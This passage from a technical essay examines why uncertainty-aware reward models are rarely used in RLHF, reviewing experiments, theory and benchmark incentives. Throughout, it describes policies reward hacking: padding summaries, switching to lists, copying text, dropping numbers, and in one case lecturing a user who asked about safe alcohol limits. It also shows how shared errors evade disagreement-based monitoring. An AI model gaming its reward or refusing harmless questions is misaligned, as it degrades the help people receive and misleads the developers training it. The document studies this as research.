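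Rescaling first makes sense for two qualities that matter about equally, such as accuracy and tone, but rescaling a variance removes the information the developer wanted. Variances of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 produce the same rescaled values as 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 10. NeMo-RL added this kind of combination in March 2026, so a developer could easily switch it on for other reasons and break the uncertainty penalty.

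These problems are hard to find because the code runs and the reward goes up in every case, but none is hard to fix once found.

### Calibration while the policy changes

An uncertainty penalty that works at the start of training may not work later. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

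This result partly supports uncertainty estimates, since an ensemble should disagree more on unfamiliar answers. But it also means that the effect of any fixed setting changes during training. A filter that removes 5% of answers at the first step may remove far more by the last. Most practical ensembles also share their pretraining, which makes them understate the uncertainty.

To check calibration, a developer collects, for example, all the comparisons where the reward model gave one answer about a 70% chance of being preferred, and counts how often raters preferred it. Old comparisons only show how well the model is calibrated on old answers, so the team needs new labels to check it on the current policy's answers. A group of 100 comparisons gives a percentage with a standard error of up to 5 points, so a check across ten probability levels needs about 1,000 new comparisons each time. A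 lab that collects feedback in rounds would have these labels anyway, but a team working from a fixed public dataset would not.

Ordinary training data makes calibration harder. Hahami and colleagues point out that a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. They suggest keeping the raters' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual one. They also suspect that a hand-tuned λ may be compensating for a badly calibrated variance. If so, the tuned value would stop working when the calibration changed.

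### How far RewardUQ fills the gap

Until recently, a team also had little guidance about which estimator to build. *RewardUQ*, a paper from ETH Zurich published in February 2026, says earlier work adopted these methods "without thorough comparison". It compares the four estimators described earlier.

They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, rejecting badly calibrated settings. Then they trained the methods on UltraFeedback and two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

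No method was consistently best, and the model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. This finding is useful because picking a better starting model is easy. It also means that a team can't just copy the winning method from a paper, but would have to repeat the comparison with its own models and data.

The four methods differed little in calibration. On the two Qwen3 models examined closely, all four had errors below 0.1 for their predictions and below 0.01 for their intervals. The interval error can be low even when the intervals are too wide to be useful, because the measure only penalizes an interval when the true probability falls outside it, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect result.

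The comparison therefore depends on the ranking score introduced earlier, which is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, CT and CF are the numbers of each that the estimator was confident about, and α is a constant that the researchers set to 0.2.

Suppose a reward model gets 100 comparisons right and 10 wrong. One uncertainty estimator is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and 2 of the wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.33. Another is confident about 70 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones, which gives 0.52. The second is probably better for picking reliable training examples. But the first might be better for a penalty against reward hacking, because a policy in training tends to find the answers that the reward model confidently overrates, and the second estimator has more than twice as many confident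 errors.

Only policy training could settle that, and the ETH team deliberately left it out to judge the estimates apart from the many other factors that affect a PPO or DPO run. They also describe full training comparisons as costly. They acknowledge that their score may not capture everything that matters in later use.

The team also released its code as an open Python package. This is the best reply to the complaint about missing tools, because developers no longer have to write the four estimators, the centring term or the calibration measures from scratch. The simplest penalty also fits into existing training libraries, so little programming remains. But the package doesn't include a tested recipe for policy training, so developers would still have to work out which λ to use, how to combine the penalty with GRPO, and when to recalibrate.

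### What maintainers choose to support

*TRL v1.0*, written by the library's maintainers, gives the most detailed account from engineers of why they keep reward code simple. The role of the reward model kept changing. PPO needed one, DPO didn't, and newer methods for mathematics and code often replace it with a verifiable reward. The maintainers write that any general design based on the original kind of reward model would by now have been "obsolete twice over".

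The maintainers had already made this mistake with a common interface for judges, the various ways of evaluating a model's answers. Hardly anyone used it because it didn't match how people worked, and it remains in the code mostly as a leftover. The maintainers now prefer separate, partly duplicated programs to shared designs that might soon be out of date. This policy discourages additions like a standard interface for reward uncertainty.

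New methods enter TRL through an experimental section, where they can change or be removed at any time. The maintainers decide which ones become stable by weighing how much people use a method against how much work it takes to maintain. Few people use uncertainty-aware reward models, so they are unlikely to get stable support, and without it fewer people will try them.

Custom code also has to be maintained. Hugging Face's *TRL* has reached version 1.12. Hugging Face promises not to break the stable parts between major versions, but a team that has modified the trainer to pass a variance through it has to check its changes against each release. For example, OpenRLHF's README tells users to connect a custom reward function through a setting called `--remote_rm_url`, but according to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, that setting no longer works under its old name in version 0.10.2.

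Developers also remove parts that seem unnecessary. TRL applies no KL penalty by default, following several studies that found the penalty inessential for GRPO, and Hugging Face describes leaving it out as common practice. Omitting it saves memory because the reference model no longer has to be loaded. Meta likewise dropped the margin from Llama 3's reward model once more data had reduced the margin's benefit. Developers who are willing to remove the standard safeguard against overoptimization will want good evidence before adding a more complicated one.

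But the same maintainers take on difficult engineering when they have a clear reason. Many training systems use one program to generate answers and another to train the policy, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Hugging Face reports that this mismatch can destabilize training. TRL now corrects for it by default and offers four versions of the correction. The AI company MiniMax reduced the mismatch by increasing the numerical precision of its model's output layer, and Thinking Machines, another AI company, has explored more exact software that runs considerably slower.

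This work is at least as hard as centring an ensemble and tuning λ, but a mismatch can ruin a training run, so engineers know when they have a problem and when they have fixed it. An uncertainty penalty addresses a failure that doesn't show up in the training reward, so a team needs an independent measure of quality to tell whether the penalty helped.

A team could avoid most of these difficulties by first recording the ensemble's disagreement during training without changing the reward. TRL supports this by letting a reward function log extra numbers. A wrong λ could then do no harm, and the team would learn whether disagreement rises before quality falls. TRL's maintainers already plan automatic warnings for a policy that is "drifting off-distribution" or over-optimizing its reward. Logging alone wouldn't make a reward model uncertainty-aware in the sense used here, but it would give the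 team the evidence it needs before letting the estimate affect training.

Engineering difficulty is therefore a good explanation for small teams, which depend on public libraries and can't afford many trial runs. It is weaker for large labs, whose engineers routinely solve harder problems. The difficulty matters to these labs mainly if they expect little benefit.

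## The explanation from results: it does not fix the failures that matter

Labs have some reason to expect little benefit. Experiments show fairly consistently that several reward models are harder to exploit than one, but that some reward hacking survives, mostly the kind that every model in the ensemble rewards. If a lab's main problem is a policy that pads its answers, and all five of its reward models give padded answers higher scores, measuring their disagreement won't help.

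The experiments are hard to compare. No team can afford to have people judge every answer in a training run, so each team picked a stand-in for true quality, and that choice limits which errors its experiment can detect.

| Study | Policy | Reward models | Source of the "true" reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Five, from 7 million to 1.3 billion | The 7-billion reward model that also supplied the labels | Much less overoptimization |
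| Eisenstein and colleagues | T5-large (770 million) and PaLM-2-XXS | Five, from 220 million to 3 billion | A larger reward model trained on the same labels, and PaLM-2-Large | Less hacking, but shared errors survive |
| Banerjee and colleagues | GPT-2, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), Mistral (7 billion) | Ten heads on a 2-billion model, or a prompted judge | An 8-billion reward model, or the prompted judge itself | Steadier results, same average |
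| *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* | Pythia (1.4 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Twenty heads on a 1-billion model | A reward model trained on human preferences | Fewer harmful runs |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | One 8-billion model that predicts a mean and a spread | A reward model trained on the other half of the data | Hacking starts later |
| Pan and colleagues | None | One model that predicts cut-points | Ratings in held-out data | Better choice of which scores to trust |

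### Synthetic labels and random errors

The most favourable results for ensembles come from Coste's team. Their policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and a gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and human preferences, picked the better one. In one version of the data, the team reversed 25% of these labels at random to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. Each reward model trained on answers to 46,000 prompts.

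The team tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. There was no overoptimization in either case when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or subtracted a multiple of their variance. Plain averaging did overoptimize on the noisy labels. This is some of the best evidence that the members' disagreement is worth using, and that the benefit doesn't come from averaging alone.

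The results for PPO were weaker. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With the ensemble, adding a KL weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up clearly worse.

This setup favours the ensemble because random reversals make reward models less accurate without pushing them all the same way. Human raters can make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is long, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

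The other feature is that the gold model defines quality. Any error it shares with the ensemble, such as a bias toward long answers, counts as a success, so the experiment can't reveal it.

### Human labels and an outside judge

Eisenstein's team trained reward models on human comparisons for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing conversations helpfully. For a third task, summarizing news, the reward came from a model that checks whether a summary follows from its source. The team compared ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from five separate runs.

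When the largest reward models were used for best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. The first ensemble therefore reduced the share of lost comparisons by about one-seventh, and the second by about one-third.

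Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point, and the judge's scores showed outright reward hacking. This was most common with single reward models, and it also happened in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only with the smallest reward models.

That last result depends on the judge, a T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles. Eisenstein's team suspected that the judge's errors might match the ensembles' errors, so they also used PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on those comparisons. They prompted it to choose the better of two answers, eight times in each order, and took the majority. The ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM-2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge had. A judge trained on the same labels as the reward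 models can miss the errors that a policy exploits.

The rule for combining the scores made little difference. The plain average usually performed best or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit posts. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several reward models rather than from acting on their disagreement. Coste's noisy-label result conflicts with this, but it comes from synthetic labels, so a lab that trains on human comparisons has more reason to trust Eisenstein's.

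### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein's team then searched manually for reward hacking. They found five changes in the policies' answers that the ensemble did not prevent, even when its members were pretrained separately.

- The conversational policy began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the training comparisons were lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones. After reinforcement learning the share was roughly half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members used alone.
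- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to the length the policy reached.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original post, again exaggerating a slight preference in the data.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also dropped their numbers. A vague summary contradicts its source less often than a specific one.

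An invented example shows why disagreement gives so little warning of this. Suppose raters compared summaries of 20 to 30 words, and each extra word in that range made a summary better. Past 30 words, each extra word makes it worse by the same amount. Five reward models trained on these comparisons add an average of 0.10 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between models. None was trained on longer summaries, so all five keep adding points at about the same rate past 30 words.

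| Words beyond 20 | True gain | Ensemble's average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 30 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

At 50 words the ensemble overrates the summary by 4 points, but its members differ by only 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of 2.7, so the policy keeps adding words. A heavier penalty doesn't fix this, because the average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to length. Any multiple that cancels the reward for 30 extra words also cancels it for the first 10, which did improve the summary.

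A penalty on the variance does grow faster than the reward, but it starts to discourage extra length far too late. With λ at 0.5, the penalized reward peaks at 1,000 extra words. Moving the peak to 10 extra words would take a λ of 50, and a developer would have to know already where extra length stops helping to choose that value.

In principle this uncertainty is epistemic, since comparisons between longer summaries would correct the reward models. The ensemble misses it because its members all fit a line and differ only in its slope, when the true relationship isn't linear. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training moves answers into those distant regions.

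They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout and other estimators that ignore an answer's distance from the data have the same weakness. A Bayesian linear head accounts for distance, but it would do no better in this example because it measures uncertainty about the slope, which the comparisons already determine well.

### Why a larger ensemble does not help

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a formal version of this argument. They treat each reward model as a random draw from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce. Write r* for true quality, r̄ for the average score over all possible draws, and Rₙ for the average of n members. As n grows, the policy that is optimal for Rₙ approaches the true quality of the policy that is optimal for r̄:

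E[r* under the policy for Rₙ] → E[r* under the policy for r̄].

The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the reward models are right on average, so that r̄ = r*, a large enough ensemble gives the best possible policy. If they share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the policy that exploits that bias.

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble overrates an answer by 1 point, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the independent errors but not the shared 1-point error. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.41 for one model, 1.10 for the average of five and 1.005 for the average of 100, so averaging five models already removes most of the error that averaging can remove.

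The theorem covers averaging but not penalties for disagreement, though the example extends to those too. To calculate the variance, a developer subtracts the members' average from each score. This removes any error the members share, so the variance comes out near 1 whether the shared error is 0 or 100. A penalty can catch a shared error only if the members also disagree more on the answers they all overrate. That may happen to some extent, since Eisenstein's reward models disagreed more as training went on.

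Their pretraining result also fits the theorem. When all members start from one pretrained model, its quirks are part of their shared bias. Drawing members from several pretraining runs turns some of these quirks into differences between members, which averaging can reduce and a penalty can detect. Quirks that come from the raters, or from text used in all the pretraining runs, remain in the shared bias.

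The theorem is more useful for understanding what an ensemble can't do than for deciding how many members a lab needs, because its bound includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest score in absolute value. With scores of at most 1 and a β of 0.1, that is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles because they regarded the effect as well established.

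They would rather correct the reward model itself. They argue that its error can grow without limit even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly, because ordinary comparisons record which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. They suggest collecting the strength of each preference, as Meta did for Llama 2.

### Better estimates, later hacking

Sun's team tested whether a better uncertainty estimator would change the results. Their method, the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), gives each answer a bell curve of scores and penalizes answers whose curves overlap heavily with other answers' curves. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, an ensemble of five, a multi-head model that uses its lowest score, and a reward model trained on extra, artificially constructed comparisons.

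All five policies improved at first. With the ordinary reward model and the multi-head model, the true reward began to collapse at around step 1,500. The ensemble and the extra comparisons delayed this slightly. PURM delayed it to around step 3,000 and reached the highest true reward, but its policy then began reward hacking too.

The results depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. At 10, the method worked as described. At 0, it was only slightly better than an ordinary reward model, which suggests that most of the gain came from the uncertainty penalty. At 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

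Sun and colleagues also give examples of the hacking. When asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model replied that the question violated "fundamental principles of personal responsibility" and lectured the user. The PURM policy discussed safe limits. A lab would care about a policy that lectures harmless users, so delaying this hacking has practical value.

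The uncertainty estimate rose early in training and then declined, so it wasn't rising when the late collapse began. One would expect this if the policy had found answers that the reward model overrated with low uncertainty. The judge was also a reward model, trained on the other half of the same data, so these results would not reveal any bias that runs through the whole dataset.

The UARM method from Pan's team has not yet been tested this way, because their paper reports no trained policy. The paper does show that some estimators pick out reliable scores better than others. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.611 for a random half of the test answers. For the half each method was most confident about, it was 0.433 with an ensemble and 0.387 with UARM. UARM also did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, where it explained 98.5% of the variation in severity ratings,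 compared with 95.5% for the next best method.

But these test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers. Most of the hacks Eisenstein's team found involved answers far outside the training data, where an estimator that works well on familiar text may not work at all.

### Steadier training without a better average

Banerjee and colleagues instead wanted to lower the risk that training leaves a policy worse than it started. For each combination of policy and reward, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a version whose KL penalty grows with the variance of the reward.

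The risk fell in all seven combinations. For GPT-2, with an ensemble as the reward, it fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral, it fell from 36% to 7% with one judge but only from 48% to 41% with another. Average quality did not change. For Mistral with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, for example, it was 33.09 with ordinary PPO and 33.06 with the variance-aware version, on a scale from 1 to 100.

Steadier results would be useful to a lab that trains one final policy, but a lab that trains several and releases the best would do better with ordinary PPO, because its results vary more and its best runs score higher. If the Mistral results follow a bell curve, the best of eight ordinary runs would average about 33.7, compared with about 33.3 for the best of eight variance-aware runs.

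For Mistral and Qwen, the experiment's design also ruled out shared errors. A prompted language model gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value. The team drew the training reward at random from that range and used the midpoint as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero for every answer and a policy had no systematic mistake to exploit. The uncertainty was also aleatoric, because the range described how much people might disagree about the text.

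The published algorithm gives ordinary PPO a KL weight of 1 and variance-aware PPO a weight equal to the variance, which is about 33 for a range 20 points wide. Some of variance-aware PPO's steadiness may therefore come just from staying closer to the starting model.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by the same three researchers, comes closer to a fair test. It compares policies at their last checkpoint within a given KL distance and uses a separate reward model from AlpacaFarm as the judge. The team also changes the method, subtracting a baseline from each score and dividing the result by the variance instead of strengthening the KL penalty.

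Dividing a score by its variance can have a much larger effect than subtracting a fraction of the variance. Suppose a doubtful answer scores 3 points above the baseline with a variance of 4, and a plain answer scores 1 point above it with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of the variance gives 2.6 and 0.95, so the doubtful answer still wins. Dividing by the variance gives 0.75 and 2, so the plain answer wins.

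The table shows how often the trained policy was no better than the policy it started from, at the smallest and largest KL distances tested.

| Policy and KL limit | Ordinary PPO | Subtracting 0.1 × variance | Dividing by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia, 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

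The Qwen results are the strongest evidence here that uncertainty can help a policy of several billion parameters. But the most familiar method, the subtraction rule, did almost nothing, though it had worked for Coste's team at the λ they used. One likely reason is the lack of averaging. Coste's team subtracted the penalty from the average of five reward models, whereas each Qwen run took its reward from a single head and used the other 19 only to estimate the variance.

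A poor estimate of uncertainty can also do harm. In the paper's simulations, where the true rewards were known, ignoring uncertainty carried a risk of 3.4%. Estimating the variance from five members reduced the risk to 2.3%, but estimating it from three raised it to 5.2%.

The reward model in the language-model experiments was weak. It had trained on fewer than 10,000 comparisons, and its heads picked the answer people preferred only 58.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the loosest KL limit, ordinary PPO failed to improve Qwen in nearly two runs out of three, and a lab with that failure rate would presumably start by collecting more comparisons. Any method that discounts a reward model's scores can help more when the model is less accurate, so the gain could be much smaller with an accurate one.

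The size of the Qwen experiment is also unclear, because the paper reports 20 samples in one place and 60 to 69 in another. That uncertainty can't explain the gap between 64.3% and 4.7%, but smaller differences deserve some caution.

### Distance from production

The largest policies in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, about a quarter of the 27 billion in Gemma 3's largest version. The Qwen runs lasted 3,000 PPO steps, and a typical run took roughly an hour. Answers in the Qwen runs were at most 256 tokens long, while reasoning models write answers many times longer. In the Pythia runs, the team trained only the last two blocks of the network.

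Sun's experiment is closer to practice in some ways. Its reward model had 8 billion parameters, more than its policy, and the run was long enough for reward hacking to appear and spread. But the policy was still small, and the experiment used only one judge, which came from the same data.

Results from small models don't show whether the methods would fail on large ones. Larger reward models make fewer errors, which leaves less for an uncertainty estimate to correct, but larger policies may be better at finding the errors that remain. These papers don't show which effect would be larger, so a lab would have to pay for the experiment to find out.

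### The case for partial mitigation

A defender of these methods can accept all of this and still recommend them, because a lab only needs a reward model that resists exploitation until the planned run ends. If Sun's results carried over, a lab that trained with PURM for 2,500 steps would finish before the collapse, even though PURM only postponed it.

A modest improvement in robustness can also raise true quality more than expected. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n sampling, true quality peaks at a²/(4b), where b measures how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh the gains from optimization. Reducing b by a fifth, with a unchanged, raises the peak by a quarter.

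The surviving hacks are also some of the easiest to notice. Any reader can see that the summaries have doubled in length, and a developer can then correct for length directly. An ensemble might be worth using to suppress the odd, unpredictable errors of individual reward models, which are harder to spot.

This is a good argument for using several reward models, but a weaker one for measuring their uncertainty. In Eisenstein's experiments, a plain average captured nearly all the benefit, and a lab can get most of that benefit by merging the models, as Google did for Gemma 3. Anyone who defends measuring uncertainty as well has to rely on Coste's noisy-label results, Sun's comparison of penalty weights, and the Qwen runs. All three show a gain from the uncertainty itself, but they used a reward model as the judge.

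Partial mitigation can also create false confidence. Low disagreement within an ensemble can mean either that the rewards are sound or that the policy has found an error that every member shares, so a team that monitors disagreement may trust rewards that are wrong.

### What an adequate test would involve

A convincing test would have to separate the value of uncertainty from the value of extra reward models. That takes at least four versions of the same training run:

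- one ordinary reward model,
- five reward models with their scores averaged,
- the same five with a penalty or weighting based on their disagreement,
- one reward model with as many parameters as the five together.

The difference between the two ensemble runs shows what the uncertainty estimate adds. Each version needs its own best KL weight, since the best weights for a single reward model and an ensemble were very different in Coste's results. The team should repeat each version several times and report both average quality and the risk of a bad run.

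The labels should come from people, so the reward models pick up real biases. The policy should be about as large as one a lab would release, and the run should continue until the ordinary reward model visibly fails. If it never does, the experiment can't show whether modeling uncertainty would have prevented the failure.

People should also do the final judging, or at least a model with different pretraining that has never seen the preference data. They only need to compare the finished policies, which limits the cost. To detect a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a team needs about 800 independent comparisons. Detecting a win rate of 52% takes about 4,900.

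The team should track known hacks, such as length, lists and copying, alongside the ensemble's disagreement. If answers double in length while disagreement stays flat, the reward models share the error, so the uncertainty estimate cannot help correct it.

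## The explanation from incentives: benchmarks and release decisions do not reward it

A test like that takes several full training runs, and according to the explanation from incentives, few people at a lab want the answer enough to pay for them. Public leaderboards for reward models count correct choices, so a good uncertainty estimate doesn't improve a model's rank. Researchers hope for fewer bad answers of an unusual kind, but that benefit is hard to see in the numbers used to decide a release, while any loss of average quality shows up there at once. An uncertainty-aware reward model could therefore work well and still not be used in production.

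### What the leaderboards count

The best-known leaderboard is RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Each of its 2,985 questions pairs a better answer with a worse one. According to Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, a reward model gets a question right if it scores the better answer higher, by any margin.

Suppose two reward models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and each marks 25 of its choices as doubtful. The first model's doubtful choices include 15 of its 20 errors, so it is right on 93% of the rest. The second model marks choices at random, so its doubtful choices include only 5 errors and it is right on 80% of the rest. The first would be far more useful for filtering training data, but both score 80% on RewardBench.

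*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than its predecessor but has much the same scoring rule. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, in six domains. In five of them, a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. When a language model acts as the judge and gives two answers the same top rating, it gets half a point if one of them is correct. Choosing between the two at random would earn the same on average, so the judge gains nothing from a tie.

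The sixth domain, Ties, is a partial exception. It contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. This tests whether the sizes of the gaps between scores make sense, but not whether the model can estimate how reliable its scores are.

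A different scoring rule would solve only part of the problem. The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 language models and from people, and none comes from a policy trained against the reward model under test. Overoptimization happens on answers that such a policy finds, so the benchmark contains few exploited errors for even a perfect detector to find.

Developers tune their models to these tests. Skywork, which makes some of the highest-ranked reward models, describes filtering one source of training data in a way that improved performance in RewardBench's Safety category and largely preserved it in the other three, Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for their own. They took this as a possible sign that developers had fitted their models to the old version.

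### Where uncertainty-aware models have ranked

Uncertainty-aware models have ranked well, but not because of their uncertainty estimates. In September 2024, Lou and colleagues reported a RewardBench score of 92.9 for their model, URM, the highest of the 8-billion-parameter models they compared. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduced QRM, which predicts 19 quantiles of an answer's ratings and uses their average as the score. The table compares each model with the most similar one that outputs plain scores.

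| Uncertainty-aware model | Closest plain-score model | Benchmark | Plain | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM, 8 billion parameters | The Skywork model it started from | RewardBench | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| URM, 8 billion | The same | RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| QRM, 8 billion | ArmoRM, a similar design with single values | RewardBench | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| QRM, 27 billion | The Skywork model it started from | RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 76.7 |

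All four differences favour the uncertainty-aware model, but they are small. A gain of 0.4 points on RewardBench equals about 12 questions, if every question counts equally. More training data raises scores much more. Skywork trained its first 8-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 comparisons and its second version on about 26 million, and the RewardBench 2 score rose from 73.1 to 84.1.

URM also shows that the leaderboard can favour the version with the worse uncertainty estimate. Lou's team trained the mean μ and standard deviation σ in two ways. The first was the maximum-likelihood penalty described earlier, which teaches σ how widely ratings vary. The second drew a random score from the bell curve and penalized its squared distance from the actual rating R. Only the second version beat the Skywork model on RewardBench, so it must be the one behind the 92.9. Its average penalty is

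(μ − R)² + σ²,

which is lowest when σ is zero, whatever the ratings look like. Training therefore pushes the uncertainty estimate towards zero. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random noise made the scores more robust. They used the first version for their uncertainty experiments because its estimates were better, but a developer choosing by leaderboard rank would have picked the second.

Some researchers report calibration alongside accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the calibration error on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for an ordinary language model to 5.2% for the best trained version, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration across reward models. This somewhat weakens the explanation from incentives,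 since a developer who optimizes for accuracy also gets some calibration. But calibration on a benchmark's answers is weak evidence of how well a model estimates epistemic uncertainty on the strange answers that appear late in training. The ranking score in *RewardUQ* does reward confidence where it is warranted, but researchers designed it to compare estimators, and developers don't compete on it.

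### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Leaderboards' focus on accuracy matters because accuracy is not a good guide to the policy that a reward model produces. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra described an "objective mismatch" in RLHF, in which success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then judge the policy by other tests.

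More recent results differ between the two main uses of a reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO. Before this training, the policy's average test score was 54.1. Four of the 17 show the pattern. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

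| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, highest benchmark score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, highest benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, middling | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, poor | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on suitable prompts scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark. The policies trained with them all had final scores between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The highest-scoring reward model of all 17 hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues think this is because it started from a different language model than the policy did. They advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe rather than download the model.

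However, this experiment can't show whether reliability matters, because the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed, only its peak counted, so two reward models that differed only in how long they resisted reward hacking would have scored the same.

Which reward model looks better can depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two versions of a generative judge that reasons before giving a verdict, one fine-tuned for judging and one used off the shelf. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached a peak Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at that step. A benchmark that tests each judge once, on fixed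 answers, can't predict this reversal.

Other measures predict policy quality better than plain accuracy does:

- *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between generative judges' accuracy and the quality of the policies they trained. The judges were nearly indistinguishable by accuracy, at 73% to 76%. A score that also took the judge's reasoning into account reached 0.95.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) combines scores from six categories of prompts and compares the result with people's ratings of the trained policies. For every measure but one, the prediction improved as the combined score put more weight on a reward model's weakest categories.
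- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users. Its rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two older benchmarks, so even the improved test is a weak guide.

The result about weak categories is encouraging for people who work on uncertainty, because it suggests that a reward model's reliability in its weakest categories matters more than its average accuracy.

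Plain accuracy also treats every error as equally harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors help. In the simplest version of their model, the policy computes each answer's probability from a logit, which grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer worth 0 in 60% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 39%, and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%. The average reward is 0.205. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows, but a benchmark would still count that score as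 an error.

In this example, an uncertainty penalty would do no harm if it lowered the mediocre answer's score, but could ruin the training run if it lowered the excellent answer's score. Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for such differences. These usually correlated better with the results of RLHF, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Large labs can avoid the problem by training policies and testing those directly. The leaderboard therefore better explains the behaviour of academics and small developers, who publish reward models and want them noticed, than that of Google or OpenAI. The tests that decide a release matter more to a large lab.

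### Why a fall in rare failures is hard to see

Uncertainty estimates are supposed to help most with occasional bad failures, and these are expensive to count. Suppose an uncertainty penalty cuts the share of seriously bad answers from 0.5% to 0.25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rated answers needed from each policy is about

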